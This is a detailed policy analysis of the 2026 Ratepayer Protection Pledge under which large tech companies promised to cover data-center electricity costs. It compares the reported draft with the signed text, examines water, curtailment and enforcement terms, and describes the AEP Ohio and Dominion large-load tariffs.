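Companies would also allow cuts to new data centers' grid supply (curtailment) when households needed the power, but only "on a voluntary basis". Curtailment would therefore be optional even for companies that joined the compact, which was itself voluntary.

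This weakens the term's effect on bills more than its effect on blackouts. In an emergency, any data center that agrees to switch off helps. But if a company can refuse on the day, planners have to build enough capacity to supply it anyway. Texas took the opposite approach in 2025 with Senate Bill 6, which lets its utility commission order large customers to reduce demand or disconnect during grid emergencies. The law generally applies to customers of 75 MW or more, according to Troutman Pepper Locke.

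### What "water positive" means

Many data centers cool their servers by evaporating water, so a large one can strain a town's supply. The draft would have committed hyperscalers to being "water positive", which Cai and colleagues describe as developing or procuring enough water to support new facilities and ensuring no negative effect on local water availability or quality.

Companies normally use the phrase differently. Priest and Solomon, in *Inside Microsoft’s two-decade push to cut water intensity while scaling for growth*, define it as replenishing more water than Microsoft withdraws. Google's standard, described in Axios' *Google pushes water standards amid data center backlash* (2026), is to return more water to local watersheds than its data centers consume. Withdrawal is all the water a data center takes, while consumption is the part it doesn't return, mostly because it evaporates.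 Han and colleagues put consumption at about 75% of withdrawals for data centers, compared with roughly 12% for other users of public water. At that 75% rate, a data center that withdraws 100 million gallons a year would have to restore more than 100 million gallons under Microsoft's definition and more than about 75 million under Google's.

Companies usually replenish water by paying for projects such as repairing leaks or restoring wetlands, rather than by piping it back, and take credit for the estimated volume. Many follow *Volumetric Water Benefit Accounting 2.0*, a guide from the World Resources Institute, a research organization. A company first studies the local catchment, the area that drains into the same river or aquifer. It chooses a project, estimates the volume conservatively, and agrees with any other funders on how to divide the credit so that nobody counts the same gallon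 twice. Then it tracks the project and makes its claim. For example, if a repair stops a pipe from leaking 10,000 gallons a day, the company can claim about 3.65 million gallons a year.

The guide is voluntary. Trellis reports that Google, which applied the method to 112 projects in 2024, also helps to fund it. That is a good reason to have someone else check the estimates, though it does not make them wrong.

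A company can also be water positive overall while leaving one place with less water. For example, it might withdraw 100 million gallons each in Arizona and Wisconsin, then restore 50 million in Arizona and 160 million in Wisconsin. It would restore 10 million gallons more than it withdrew, but Arizona would be 50 million gallons short. The surplus in Wisconsin wouldn't help Arizona, because the two states draw on different rivers and aquifers and moving water over long distances is rarely practical. For this reason, the CEO Water Mandate (2021), a United Nations initiative for businesses, defines replenishment as returning water to the catchment it came from.

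Published results often don't show whether companies meet that standard. Priest and Solomon say that Microsoft replenished more water than it withdrew across its global operations in the 2025 financial year. That is a success by the company's own measure, but a global total doesn't show whether it did so in every basin. Google fell short even in total, consuming 7.2 billion gallons of fresh water in 2024 and replenishing about 4.5 billion, according to Axios.

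Even a local annual balance can miss the main problem for a town, which is how much water it must deliver on the hottest day. Han and colleagues calculate this as

peak daily demand = peaking factor × total water use ÷ number of days.

The peaking factor is the ratio of water use on the busiest day to water use on an average day. For newer data centers it is often 6 or more, because many of them use water only in hot weather. With a factor of 6, a data center that uses 73 million gallons a year averages 200,000 gallons a day but needs 1.2 million on its peak day. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) gives an extreme case in Wisconsin, where Microsoft requested 700,000 gallons for a facility's peak day against average use of 23,000. A wetland that slowly refills an aquifer does not add the treatment or pipe capacity needed on the peak day.

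Han and colleagues estimate that US data centers could need 697 million to 1,451 million gallons a day of new water capacity between 2024 and 2030, at a cost of $7 billion to $58 billion. New York City supplies about 1,000 million gallons a day. The estimate assumes that data centers become no more efficient. If their water use per unit of computing energy fell by 10% a year, the range would be 227 million to 604 million gallons a day. Companies rarely disclose their peak use, so the estimates assume an average peaking factor of 4.5. They also add up peaks that would occur on different days in different places. These limitations make the figures more useful for judging scale than for forecasting.

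Han and colleagues propose that companies also commit to being "Pipe Neutral", adding as much capacity to the local system as they take. They measure this with a score:

(capacity added − capacity allocated to the data center) ÷ capacity the town has available.

If a town has 2 million gallons a day to spare and allocates 1.2 million to a data center that adds no capacity, the score is −0.6. If the company pays for 1.5 million gallons a day of new capacity, the score is +0.15. The draft's promise to "develop" water supplies comes close to this idea and would have been stricter than the industry's usual definition. But the draft also let companies "procure" supplies instead, which they could do by becoming customers of the town's water utility.

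The water term could also have worked against the electricity terms. The easiest way to use less water is to cool with air, which takes more power. Han and colleagues report that evaporating water reduces peak power demand by 10% to 35% compared with dry cooling. A data center that would draw 500 MW at its peak with dry cooling might draw 325 to 450 MW with evaporative cooling. Switching to air would save local water but add demand on the hottest afternoons, which in much of the country determine how big the grid has to be. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether water or grid capacity is scarcer locally, so one national rule is a poor fit.

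An analysis of 472 large US data centers, described in the Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026), attributed about three quarters of their operational water use to generating their electricity, often in other places. It is unclear whether the draft counted this water. ITIF's *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026) notes that no accurate national data exist on how much water data centers consume, so any promise about water use would have been difficult to check.

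### Schools, noise and traffic

The remaining promises did not directly concern electricity bills. Companies would set up AI "educational awareness programs" in nearby communities and public schools, and adopt best practices to limit noise, traffic and other disruption in residential neighborhoods. Politico's account gives no budget or curriculum for the programs and no decibel limit for noise. Without such a limit or a named standard, "best practices" could mean whatever a company already does.

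These terms make sense as a response to local politics. Atlanta and New Orleans had restricted new data centers, and City AM's *Trump calls on Big Tech to protect households from AI power costs* reports that opposition delayed or blocked more than two dozen projects in January 2026. Lower electricity rates won't resolve neighbors' complaints about noise from cooling fans, however.

### What the government offered in return

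The federal government would support faster connection of new data centers to the bulk power system, the high-voltage network that carries electricity across regions. This could be valuable because a finished data center may have to wait for grid equipment. Hitchcock (2026), in *Unpacking President Trump’s Directive to Big Tech*, notes that regulators were already proposing to offer developers faster connections in exchange for concessions.

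Utilities and grid operators connect customers to the grid under rules that FERC and the states oversee, so the administration could offer its support but not a connection date.

Faster connections could also undermine the promise to protect households. If a data center connects in 2027 and the power plant its owner is paying for opens in 2030, other customers face three years of extra demand without the extra supply. The draft could have prevented this by allowing faster connection only if the new supply was ready or the owner firmly promised to curtail the data center's power use until then, but Politico reported no such condition.

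### What was missing

Politico's account mentions no penalty for a company that breaks its commitments and no one to check compliance. Troutman Pepper Locke wrote two weeks later that details on monitoring and enforcement "remain limited". Politico's account also gives no baseline for "harmless" and no deadline for any of the commitments.

The draft also didn't address tax breaks. Cai and colleagues noted that it had no equivalent of Microsoft's promise on local taxes. Tax breaks don't appear on electricity bills, but they affect whether a data center pays its own way. A company could pay an extra $20 million a year for power and receive a $20 million tax exemption from the same state, whose residents would be protected from higher electricity bills but would cover the exemption through their taxes.

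An earlier White House agreement shows why the lack of monitoring matters. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments on AI safety from leading companies. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided these into 30 yes-or-no tests and looked for public evidence that each of 16 companies had passed. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The average was 17% for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained AI system.

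The five companies that Politico named as possible signatories all scored at least 60%, so the record does not suggest that large companies ignore such promises. A low score can also reflect secrecy, because Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had disclosed. And a high score doesn't show that the agreement changed anything, since a company may already have been doing the same things. Wang and colleagues mainly criticized the lack of any way to find out. They recommended precise goals, a statement of what evidence would show success, and public reports, for example six months after signing, but the draft as reported had none of these.

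### Who else would have had to act

A company could have kept some of the promises on its own, such as signing a contract with the developer of a new power plant, quieting its cooling fans or paying for a school program. But the terms that mattered most for electricity bills depended on decisions by others.

A formula spreads the cost of PJM's regional transmission lines across utilities in several states, so a company in Virginia that wanted to pay for a whole line could not simply send money to households in Maryland. PJM and FERC would have to change the formula, or the company's utility would need an approved agreement to collect the money and credit it to everyone else.

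Rates and long-term contracts usually need a state commission's approval. Curtailment needs an agreed procedure so that a grid operator knows whom to call and how much demand will drop. Nick Zenkin, an analyst at Latitude Media, said FERC has no authority to enforce the signed pledge. He said state commissions could write its terms into their rules, but "nothing in the pledge requires them to". FERC also had no authority to enforce the draft, and nothing in the draft required state commissions to adopt its terms.

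### The case for a voluntary agreement, and the case against

A voluntary agreement had several advantages for the administration. It needed no vote in Congress or long proceeding at FERC, and companies that had agreed to its terms would have little reason to challenge them in court. It could also cover subjects that no single regulator controls, from transmission to noise. Wang and colleagues note that voluntary measures can align practices across jurisdictions with different legal systems, which is useful in the United States because each state sets its own retail rates.

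Officials also believed that public promises would create accountability, according to Bloomberg. When the pledge was signed in March, a senior White House official told Long and Behr that companies were unlikely to go "rogue" because they need many government approvals to build. This is a reasonable point, but state and local governments grant most of those approvals and were not parties to the draft.

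The companies could afford to comply. Ryan Wiser of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory said at a seminar in early March that utilities had never before had large customers with the money and profit margins to pay their own way. But each company still has a reason to pay less if its rivals do. Unlike a law or a utility tariff, a voluntary agreement doesn't bind developers that decline to sign, and a developer that avoids the cost of new power plants can offer cheaper computing than one that accepts it.

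Two days after Politico's report, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the GRID Act, a mandatory alternative. According to Troutman Pepper Locke, the bill would require new data centers of 20 MW or more to get their power from sources other than the grid and would give existing ones ten years to do the same. This requirement would be far easier to enforce than the draft compact's promise to protect households "in every manner possible". But it would also stop data centers from sharing the grid's fixed costs, which is the main way they can lower other customers' bills.

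The draft might have been most useful as evidence in state rate cases. A company that had publicly promised to pay 100% of the cost of its power plants and transmission upgrades would find it awkward to ask a state commission to let it pay less, and a consumer advocate could quote the promise. The terms on generation and transmission would be the strongest evidence because they specified a percentage or the full cost, whereas a company could answer the promise on household rates by saying it had done everything possible.

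## From the draft to the signed pledge, 9 February to 4 March 2026

### Company promises before the pledge

Two days after Politico reported the draft, Anthropic, maker of the Claude AI models, published its own promise on electricity costs. Plautz (2026), in *Anthropic pledges to cover data center electricity costs*, called the promise similar to the agreement the White House was discussing with large technology companies.

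Anthropic's *Covering electricity price increases* says the company will pay for 100% of the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centers, through higher monthly charges. The company will also work to bring new generation online to match their demand. Until then, it will work with utilities and outside experts to estimate and cover the price increases its demand causes.

Anthropic's promise on prices went further than anything Politico reported in the draft, because it covered increases in market prices, which can remain even when a data center pays for all of its own equipment. Anthropic did not explain how it would settle disagreements over the estimate or get money to customers of other utilities.

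Anthropic offered less on leased data centers than the draft did. The company applied its commitments to data centers it develops with partners, but said only that it was "exploring further ways" to address the effects of capacity it rents in existing data centers.

OpenAI had already promised on 20 January that its Stargate data centers would not raise local electricity prices. According to Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades*, a developer will build new generation and storage to cover most of the demand at one Texas campus, while the Michigan data center will use the local utility's existing power plants and new batteries. Batteries can help at the busiest hours but don't produce electricity, so the Michigan data center adds much more demand than supply.

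### The State of the Union and the missing details

Trump announced the agreement in his State of the Union address on 24 February. He said he was telling major technology companies that "they have the obligation to provide for their own power needs". According to WHYY's *Trump said data centers should build their own power source*, he added that they could build power plants "as part of their factory". The news site NOTUS noted that he did not say which companies had agreed.

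The draft had called for companies to pay for new generation, whoever built it, while the speech emphasized companies building their own plants. Energy Secretary Wright said afterward that the companies would also "advance some money to add additions to the grid". He did not say how much, or who would receive it.

The next day, even Republicans who wanted such protections were asking the administration what the agreement contained, according to Politico's *Maybe a handshake deal* (2026). It was unclear whether the negotiations were over. Chuck Hufstetler, a Republican state senator in Georgia, called the announcement "maybe a handshake deal" and hoped something would codify it. He had a bill to stop power companies from passing data center costs on to consumers, and thought the president's backing would help states strengthen their laws. But that same day, a Georgia Senate panel advanced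 a version of the bill with fewer protections.

Democrats were harsher. Representative Frank Pallone of New Jersey called the plan a "toothless, empty promise". Steve Padilla, a California state senator, gave Trump credit for recognizing the problem but said solving it would take more than "a handshake and a photo op". One person familiar with the arrangement told Politico that it would mirror promises the companies had already made, and that only their "unwillingness to make the president angry" would bind them.

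Trump said of the agreement, "I made it mandatory", in Corpus Christi, Texas, on 27 February. Six people familiar with the plan told Colman and Long (2026), in *War and uncertainty cloud Trump’s AI pledge rollout*, that the federal government could not enforce it. The pledge that companies signed on 4 March was voluntary.

### The signing on 4 March

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House on 4 March. They included all five companies Politico had named as possible signatories of the draft. Anthropic did not sign. Power Magazine mentions Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War over military use of its models, and Trump's order on 27 February that federal agencies stop using its tools. The order does not explain why Anthropic was not on the list of seven companies, because Politico had published that list a day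 earlier.

The ceremony took place during the war with Iran, which Trump discussed first. Soon after, in his best-known remark about data centers, he said the companies "need some PR help" because people think a new data center will push up electricity prices. According to the transcript, Senate Democrats' *President Trump Delivers Remarks at an Energy Ratepayer Protection Roundtable* (2026), he then denied that this was happening, but said that "for the areas where it did happen", it would not happen again. He also predicted that communities that had rejected data centers would now want them. Latitude Media took the "PR help" remark as an admission that the deal was largely about public perception. That is a fair reading of the remark alone, but in the same speech Trump also predicted that the pledge would lower bills, although he said this would take a little time.

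Some of his other claims did not match the pledge or the forecasts. He said the companies were "not going to be taking from the grid", but the pledge lets them buy power and requires them to pay for grid upgrades. He also said energy demand would more than triple by 2035. Power Magazine reports that the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, estimates data centers used 177 to 192 terawatt-hours in 2024 and could use up to 793 by 2030. Reaching 793 would raise the country's total electricity use by only about 15%.

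Trump promised companies approval for their power plants within two to four weeks. Long and Behr point out that states, not the federal government, are mainly responsible for approving new power plants.

Several executives added promises of their own. Ruth Porat of Google said the company would shift computing work during extreme weather, which reduces a data center's demand when the grid is strained. Gwynne Shotwell, speaking for xAI, promised to develop 1.2 gigawatts of power as the main source for its supercomputers on the Tennessee–Mississippi border. She said xAI would also build water recycling plants to protect about 4.7 billion gallons a year in the Memphis aquifer. The pledge itself contains no commitment to reduce demand or protect water, so these promises applied only to Google and xAI.

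### What changed between the draft and the pledge

The table compares Politico's account of the draft with the signed text that the White House published. "Not reported" marks a term that Politico's account does not mention but that could still have been in the full draft.

| Subject | Draft, as reported on 9 February | Pledge, signed on 4 March | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New power supply | Pay 100% of the cost of new generation needed to serve data centers | "Build, bring, or buy" supply for new demand and pay its full cost, using "new or otherwise additive" plants | Kept, with more detail |
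| Extra supply for the public | Not reported | Add more capacity "where possible" | Added |
| Grid upgrades | Pay the full cost of current or future transmission upgrades needed to connect new data centers | Pay for all new delivery upgrades needed to serve data centers, "including adequate network upgrade costs" | Kept, reworded |
| Commitment to pay | Sign long-term electricity contracts | Negotiate separate rates and pay them "whether they use the electricity or not" | Reworded |
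| Household prices | Work with regulators to hold residential prices harmless "in every manner possible" and ideally reduce them | Protect consumers from price hikes and lower their costs in the long term | Reworded |
| Backup generators | Use noncritical generators in emergencies | Make backup generation available in times of scarcity, "whenever possible" | Kept, with a qualification |
| Local hiring and job training | Not reported | Hire locally and set up programs to develop relevant skills | Added |
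| AI education | Set up awareness programs in nearby communities and public schools | None | No longer appears |
| Leased data centers | Apply the same principles to leased capacity | None | No longer appears |
| Curtailment | Allow cuts to new data centers' supply, voluntarily | None | No longer appears |
| Water | Be "water positive" | None | No longer appears |
| Noise and traffic | Follow best practices near homes | None | No longer appears |
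| Faster interconnection | The federal government would support it | None | No longer appears |

The administration did not publicly explain these changes. A White House official called the draft outdated on the day Politico reported it, so some of the changes may have been made before then.

The new payment term improved on the draft for other ratepayers, because the draft's long-term contracts had no reported minimum payment. But the pledge doesn't say how long companies must keep paying, so a company that quit early could still leave stranded costs. Combining the two versions, with a long contract and a minimum charge, would protect ratepayers best.

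The payment term also applies to power and infrastructure that are "brought online" to serve a data center. A company that cancels its project while the utility is still building the substation could argue that it owes nothing under this term. Whether other customers then pay for the half-built substation depends on the company's contract with the utility.

Dropping the term on leased data centers weakened the pledge considerably, since colocation companies' buildings account for nearly half of US data center electricity use. The pledge refers to "their data centers" and to places where companies "build data centers", so a signatory could argue that it doesn't cover buildings the signatory rents. A state commission could still set the same rates for colocation companies and for companies that own their data centers, but the signatories have not promised to support that.

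Dropping the curtailment term mattered less because it was optional. The signatories still agree to coordinate with grid operators to make the grid more reliable, which could include using less power at peak times.

### The wording that decides how much companies owe

The pledge's most sweeping sentence is a request from Trump, who "is calling on" the companies to supply all the energy needed to build and operate data centers and to pay the full cost, "no matter what". The companies' own promise, which follows, covers only "their new energy demands". A company could therefore say that its promise on power supply does not cover its existing data centers, even if Trump's request includes them.

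The text lets companies "build, bring, or buy" power but does not define any of the three terms. The law firm Perkins Coie says in *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection* that new gas plants, restarted nuclear plants and existing contracts with plants under construction might all qualify. If existing contracts qualify, a company could count a deal it made before signing the pledge.

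State law also limits a company's choices. In many states the local utility has a monopoly on retail sales, so a company cannot buy power for its data center from an independent plant and has to persuade the utility to build or buy the supply. R Street Institute's *State utility laws are the primary barrier* argues that states should let business customers choose their suppliers, which would make the promise easier to keep. This change would help companies that want to finance new plants, but it would also let them buy from existing ones, so the pledge's requirement for additional supply would still matter.

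That requirement depends on the phrase "new or otherwise additive", which is hard to test. Suppose a company buys the entire output of an 800 MW nuclear plant. If the plant had closed and reopens because of the contract, the purchase adds 800 MW. If the plant would have closed without the contract, the purchase also adds 800 MW, but only compared with a closure that never happened. If the plant would have kept running anyway, the purchase adds nothing.

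Microsoft has agreed to buy power from the former Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which is reopening under a new name. Amazon has a deal for a data center next to Susquehanna, a Pennsylvania nuclear plant that was already running. Inside Climate News' *Big Tech Signs Trump Pledge to Pay Data-Center Power Costs* lists both as examples of companies supplying their own power, but only the reopening clearly adds to the total power supply.

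Like the draft as reported, the pledge sets no date by which the new supply must be ready, so a data center could still open years before the plant its owner is paying for.

The pledge's wording on grid costs can be read in two ways. It says that companies will pay for "all" new delivery upgrades, but then refers to "adequate network upgrade costs". Suppose a utility spends $100 million on a substation and a data center uses 60% of the added capacity. A consumer advocate could argue that the data center should pay the full $100 million because the utility would not have built the substation without it. The company could argue that $60 million is adequate because other customers will use the rest of the capacity.

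The stated purpose of the payment is to keep these expenses from reaching "the ordinary household". This wording favors the consumer advocate, at least until other customers need the spare capacity, but it offers less help to a shop or a farm. The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, omits "adequate" and says that companies will cover the cost of all the upgrades their data centers require. Voters who read only the summary would think the companies had promised more than they had.

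The companies promised extra capacity for the public only "where possible", and the text doesn't specify who decides what is possible. Trump spoke of this surplus as a near certainty. It is the part of the supply commitment most likely to lower prices. If a company adds 500 MW of demand and 500 MW of equally reliable supply at the same time, the market is roughly where it started, so the company has to add more than it uses to push prices down.

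The companies promise to "voluntarily negotiate" rates with utilities and states. As with the draft, a company can keep this promise without achieving the intended result, because a state commission has the final say. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told reporters that the negotiations would be voluntary too, according to Long and Behr.

### What Proclamation 11014 did

On the day of the signing, Trump also issued Proclamation 11014, which appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 9 March. Its introduction says the companies "guarantee" that data centers' energy needs will not increase household electricity costs. The pledge does not use that word, but says the companies agree to protect consumers from price hikes through measures that include the five points. The Regulatory Assistance Project's *Ratepayer protection reality part 1* attributes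 the guarantee to the companies, but the wording comes from the proclamation.

A proclamation is a formal announcement by the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019) divides proclamations into ceremonial ones, such as George Washington's declaration of a day of Thanksgiving in 1789, and substantive ones, which usually concern trade, national emergencies or federal land. A presidential document can have the force of law only if the president issues it under a power granted by the Constitution or Congress, as the Service's *Executive Orders* explains. For example, a proclamation creating a national monument has legal force because Congress gave the president that power in the Antiquities Act of 1906.

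The White House text of the proclamation cites the Constitution and laws of the United States in general, without naming a statute. It has two operative clauses. One declares that the pledge and its commitments "effectuate the national policy of the United States". The other records that seven unnamed leading technology companies accepted the terms that day. Neither clause orders any action, sets a deadline or creates a penalty. In practical effect, the proclamation is therefore much closer to a ceremonial one, such as Washington's for a day of Thanksgiving, than to one that creates a national monument.

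Trump could have gone further by issuing an executive order directing federal agencies to collect information on the companies' progress. The order could not have set household rates, which the states control, and a later president could have revoked it.

The pledge is not part of any statute or regulation. Perkins Coie says it is enforced mainly through reputational and political pressure, and Inside Climate News notes that companies can leave whenever they like. A signatory takes on a legal duty when it signs a contract with a utility or when a state commission approves a rate. The White House copy from July, when governors signed, leaves the five points unchanged and adds only an addendum for the governors.

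### Was there anything left to promise?

Critics agreed that the federal government couldn't enforce the pledge, but they had conflicting reasons for expecting little from it. Brian Janous, a former head of energy at Microsoft, argued after the State of the Union that the companies' promises were meaningless because "data centers have been paying their own way from day one". Ari Peskoe of Harvard told Inside Climate News that utilities wanted to attract data centers and profit from the boom, so they were not charging them the full cost of upgrades.

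The state proceedings that Martin and Peskoe studied support Peskoe's view in at least some cases. If Peskoe is right, the pledge could help where companies ask for rates that cover their full costs, although utilities would still have a reason to offer them lower ones. The pledge would be harmless but redundant if Janous were right everywhere.

The administration partly accepted that the pledge was not new. A senior White House official told Long and Behr that it was "formalizing" practices large developers were already moving toward. Google's head of data center energy likewise said that signing affirmed a "long-held commitment". Even so, Perkins Coie expected the pledge to become a benchmark in disputes over costs, including for companies that had not signed.

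### Enforcement and reporting

Lena Moffitt of Evergreen Action, an environmental group, objected that ratepayers had no way to check whether companies kept their promises (Boak and Daly, 2026, *Trump says deal on data centers will lower electricity prices*). Power Magazine found no provision in the White House's account for independent audits, penalties, or a method for deciding whether a company had covered enough of its costs.

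Kratsios replied in general terms at the signing that the companies were making themselves "accountable to you, Mr. President, and to the American people". None of the supporting statements that the White House collected in *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* promises public reports. In one, Juan Londoño of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, which favors limited government, defends the voluntary approach, saying it lets companies choose whether to add generation, pay for upgrades or negotiate rates. But the pledge asks companies to do all three, and a company that did only one could leave households exposed to the other costs.

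Without new legislation, each signatory could have published a yearly list of its new data centers, their peak demand, the supply it had added and the upgrades it had paid for. These lists would have shown whether supply was keeping up with demand, though they would not have proved that household bills were unaffected.

Amanda Garcia of the Southern Environmental Law Center argued that even a binding clause would have been impractical, because hundreds of state and local bodies make the key decisions. Her objection applies to any national agreement, however strict. The National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners, which represents state regulators, cautiously welcomed the pledge and stressed that preventing cost shifts was the states' job.

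In July, Klaus and MacCarthy (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement*. They credit the pledge with making it politically easier for states to act and want legislatures and commissions to turn it into detailed rules. Brookings, which published their article, discloses that it receives donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

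### Turbines and market prices

A company can pay for its own power plant and still raise costs for other people, because it competes with utilities for equipment. Long and Behr report that rising estimates of demand were pushing up the prices of turbine generators, copper, aluminum, steel and labor. Suppose a utility needs a $500 million gas plant to replace an old one for its existing customers, and this competition raises the price by a fifth. The customers would owe another $100 million, even if every data center in the state had paid for its own plant in full. Perkins Coie notes that the pledge doesn't address competition for turbines or fuel.

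Shortages can also delay the new supply. Jon Gordon of Advanced Energy United, an industry group, doubted that companies could build plants fast enough, according to The Decoder's *Tech giants make non-binding White House pledge*. The administration's answer was to speed up permitting. In September 2025, the Environmental Protection Agency had issued guidance that let developers begin some construction before receiving an air permit, which could save months. Environmental groups disputed the agency's authority to allow this. Faster permits help developers who already have turbines but don't shorten the wait for manufacturers to deliver new ones.

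The pledge also did not change existing market prices. PJM's past capacity auctions had locked in prices until 2028. Joseph Bowring, PJM's market monitor, told Inside Climate News that bills would therefore not reflect the pledge for at least about two years, even if everyone carried it out immediately.

Those auctions had become expensive for households. The Regulatory Assistance Project, which advises regulators, cites Chicago, where the standard residential price for generation rose by 3 cents per kilowatt-hour in June 2025, to about 10 cents. The increase added roughly $100 to $200 a year to most household bills, and the local utility attributed it mainly to the capacity auction. The Regulatory Assistance Project blames data centers, but also slow permits, long waits to connect power plants and changes to PJM's rules. It concludes that the companies will struggle to keep a guarantee that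 households will pay no more.

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, predicted that the pledge would lower prices as companies paid for grid upgrades and sold their surplus power. Prices could fall once enough new plants are running, but that would not help households paying higher prices in the meantime. In February, Anthropic had committed to covering price increases until new supply arrived, and the pledge could have included the same promise.

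### Neighbors' other complaints

Environmental groups objected that the pledge did not specify what kind of power companies should add. The Sierra Club feared that the pledge would speed up the construction of gas plants, and Inside Climate News noted that it had no safeguards or reporting requirements for air and water quality. Residents of South Memphis were already protesting against gas turbines at an xAI site.

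The industry hoped that the pledge would win over local officials. The day after the signing, the technology trade group NetChoice wrote in *Tech Signs the White House’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge* that residents' concerns about energy use "have been answered" and that states and localities can now welcome data centers. This was premature, because the companies had only promised to negotiate rates that commissions had yet to approve.

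It also overestimated how much of the opposition was about bills. Klaus and MacCarthy cite a Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed building data centers. Only 15% of those opponents gave higher utility bills or energy costs as a reason, while 50% mentioned the effect on resources and 22% quality of life. The draft's terms on water, noise and traffic had addressed some of those complaints, but the pledge the companies signed omitted those terms.

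## State rules and utility tariffs that make data centers pay

The separate rates promised in the pledge take effect only when a state commission approves a contract or a tariff (a utility's published prices and terms for a class of customers). Many commissions had started work on such rates before the draft existed. Ohio approved a tariff for data centers served by AEP Ohio in July 2025, and Virginia created a new class for very large customers that November.

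### The parts of a large-load tariff

A large-load tariff is a set of rates and contract terms that a regulator approves only for very large customers. Utilities write their own tariffs, but CoBank's *The state of large load rate design* finds that recent filings increasingly follow one pattern.

The tariff first sets a size threshold. State definitions of a large load range from 20 to 100 MW, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures' survey *Data Centers Legislative Trends* (2026). Individual utilities can set higher thresholds. The Kentucky Public Service Commission applied Kentucky Power's new terms only to customers adding 150 MW or more. A high threshold exempts ordinary factories, but it gives developers a reason to build just below it. AEP Ohio's tariff guards against this by combining the loads of separate buildings at one location.

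The customer then commits to a set number of years, usually after a ramp period in which the data center fills with servers. During the contract it owes a minimum charge, backed by collateral such as cash, a bank's letter of credit or a parent company's guarantee. The collateral matters because a minimum charge is worth little if the company that owes it has no assets. A customer that leaves early pays an exit fee.

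The tariff or a separate agreement also determines who pays for the connection and the grid upgrades needed to support it. A customer can pay up front, pay over time through its monthly rates, or owe the money only if it cancels. Up-front payment is safest for other ratepayers, because the utility never has to recover the cost from anyone else.

### AEP Ohio's data center tariff

AEP Ohio stopped taking new data center requests in central Ohio in March 2023. More than 50 customers were soon waiting for a combined 30,000 MW, in an area where existing peak demand was about 4,000 MW. In May 2024 the utility asked the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) for a special tariff, and the parties proposed two rival settlements. Microsoft, Amazon's data center company, Google and the Data Center Coalition backed one (PUCO, 2025). AEP Ohio, the commission's own staff, the state's consumer advocate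 and Walmart backed the other, which the commission adopted with a small change on 9 July 2025. The following month Walmart (2025) filed the Ohio order as an exhibit in a Florida rate case, which is one way such rules spread between states.

The tariff covers new data center demand above 25 MW. Its minimum charge rises with size:

- up to 75 MW of contracted power, the customer pays for at least 15 MW plus 85% of everything above 25 MW;
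- above 75 MW, it pays for at least 57.5 MW plus everything above 75 MW, but never more than 85% of the contract.

A data center just over the threshold must therefore pay for 60% of its contracted power. The share rises to about 77% at 75 MW and 85% at 117 MW or more. Billed demand also cannot fall below 85% of the customer's highest demand in the previous 11 months. The earlier tariff's minimum was 65%, according to the law firm Vorys.

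The contract lasts for eight years after a ramp of up to four years. A customer may leave five years after the ramp ends if it pays at least three more years of minimum charges, so leaving at the first opportunity costs about as much as staying to the end and using little power. If a company cancels its project or delays it by more than a year, it must repay everything AEP Ohio has spent on building for it. The pledge is weaker on this point because its payment term covers only equipment "brought online".

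The technology companies' settlement was less strict but still included a minimum charge, which would have been capped at 75% to 85%, with lower caps for longer contracts. The settlement would have applied to every kind of customer above 50 MW, but only where AEP Ohio could prove that the transmission system was short of capacity. The Data Center Coalition conceded that the two versions differed in degree.

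The companies also argued that a tariff for data centers alone was unlawful discrimination. The commission replied that Ohio law forbids only discrimination without a reasonable basis. It found that the scale of the requests and the risk that a single industry's demand would not appear provided that basis. The evidence for requiring collateral was weaker. AEP Ohio admitted it knew of no customer of 25 MW or more that had gone bankrupt in the past ten years. The commission kept the requirement but let a financial sponsor post the collateral if the sponsor also signs the contract.

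Manufacturers objected too. In *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025), the Ohio Manufacturers' Association complains that nobody produced an analysis to justify the minimum charges, and says its own expert warned of several billion dollars in new costs. It also points out that AEP credited the minimums with raising its revenue. Higher revenue from data centers does not by itself harm anyone else, and can help if it pays for shared lines. But the complaint about evidence has some force, because the order relies on studies showing that the grid would be overloaded. Those studies are a good reason to want commitments from data centers, but they do little to show whether 85% is the right number.

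### Dominion's GS-5 class

Dominion serves the country's largest concentration of data centers, in northern Virginia. The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Final Order* (2025), issued on 25 November, creates a new Dominion rate class, GS-5, from 1 January 2027. It covers any customer of 25 MW or more on one site whose average demand is at least 75% of its peak. The definition does not name data centers, but few other businesses use that much power so steadily.

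| Term | AEP Ohio data center tariff | Dominion GS-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 9 July 2025 | 25 November 2025 |
| Customers covered | New data center demand above 25 MW | Any customer of 25 MW or more with steady demand |
| Contract | Ramp of up to 4 years, plus 8 years | 14 years, including a ramp of up to 4 years |
| Minimum charge, as a share of contracted power | 60% to 85%, rising with size | 85% for distribution, 85% for transmission, 60% for generation |
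| Collateral | Half of the contract's minimum charges, for customers without a strong credit rating | $1.5 million per MW, reduced by up to 70% for good credit |
| Exit fee | At least three years of minimum charges | All minimum charges left in the contract |
| Reducing the contract | Up to 25%, if another data center takes it | Up to 20% free, and another 30% if another customer takes it |

Dominion would require $750 million in collateral for a 500 MW data center, or $225 million if the customer has the best credit. The utility returns one-fourteenth of the collateral each year.

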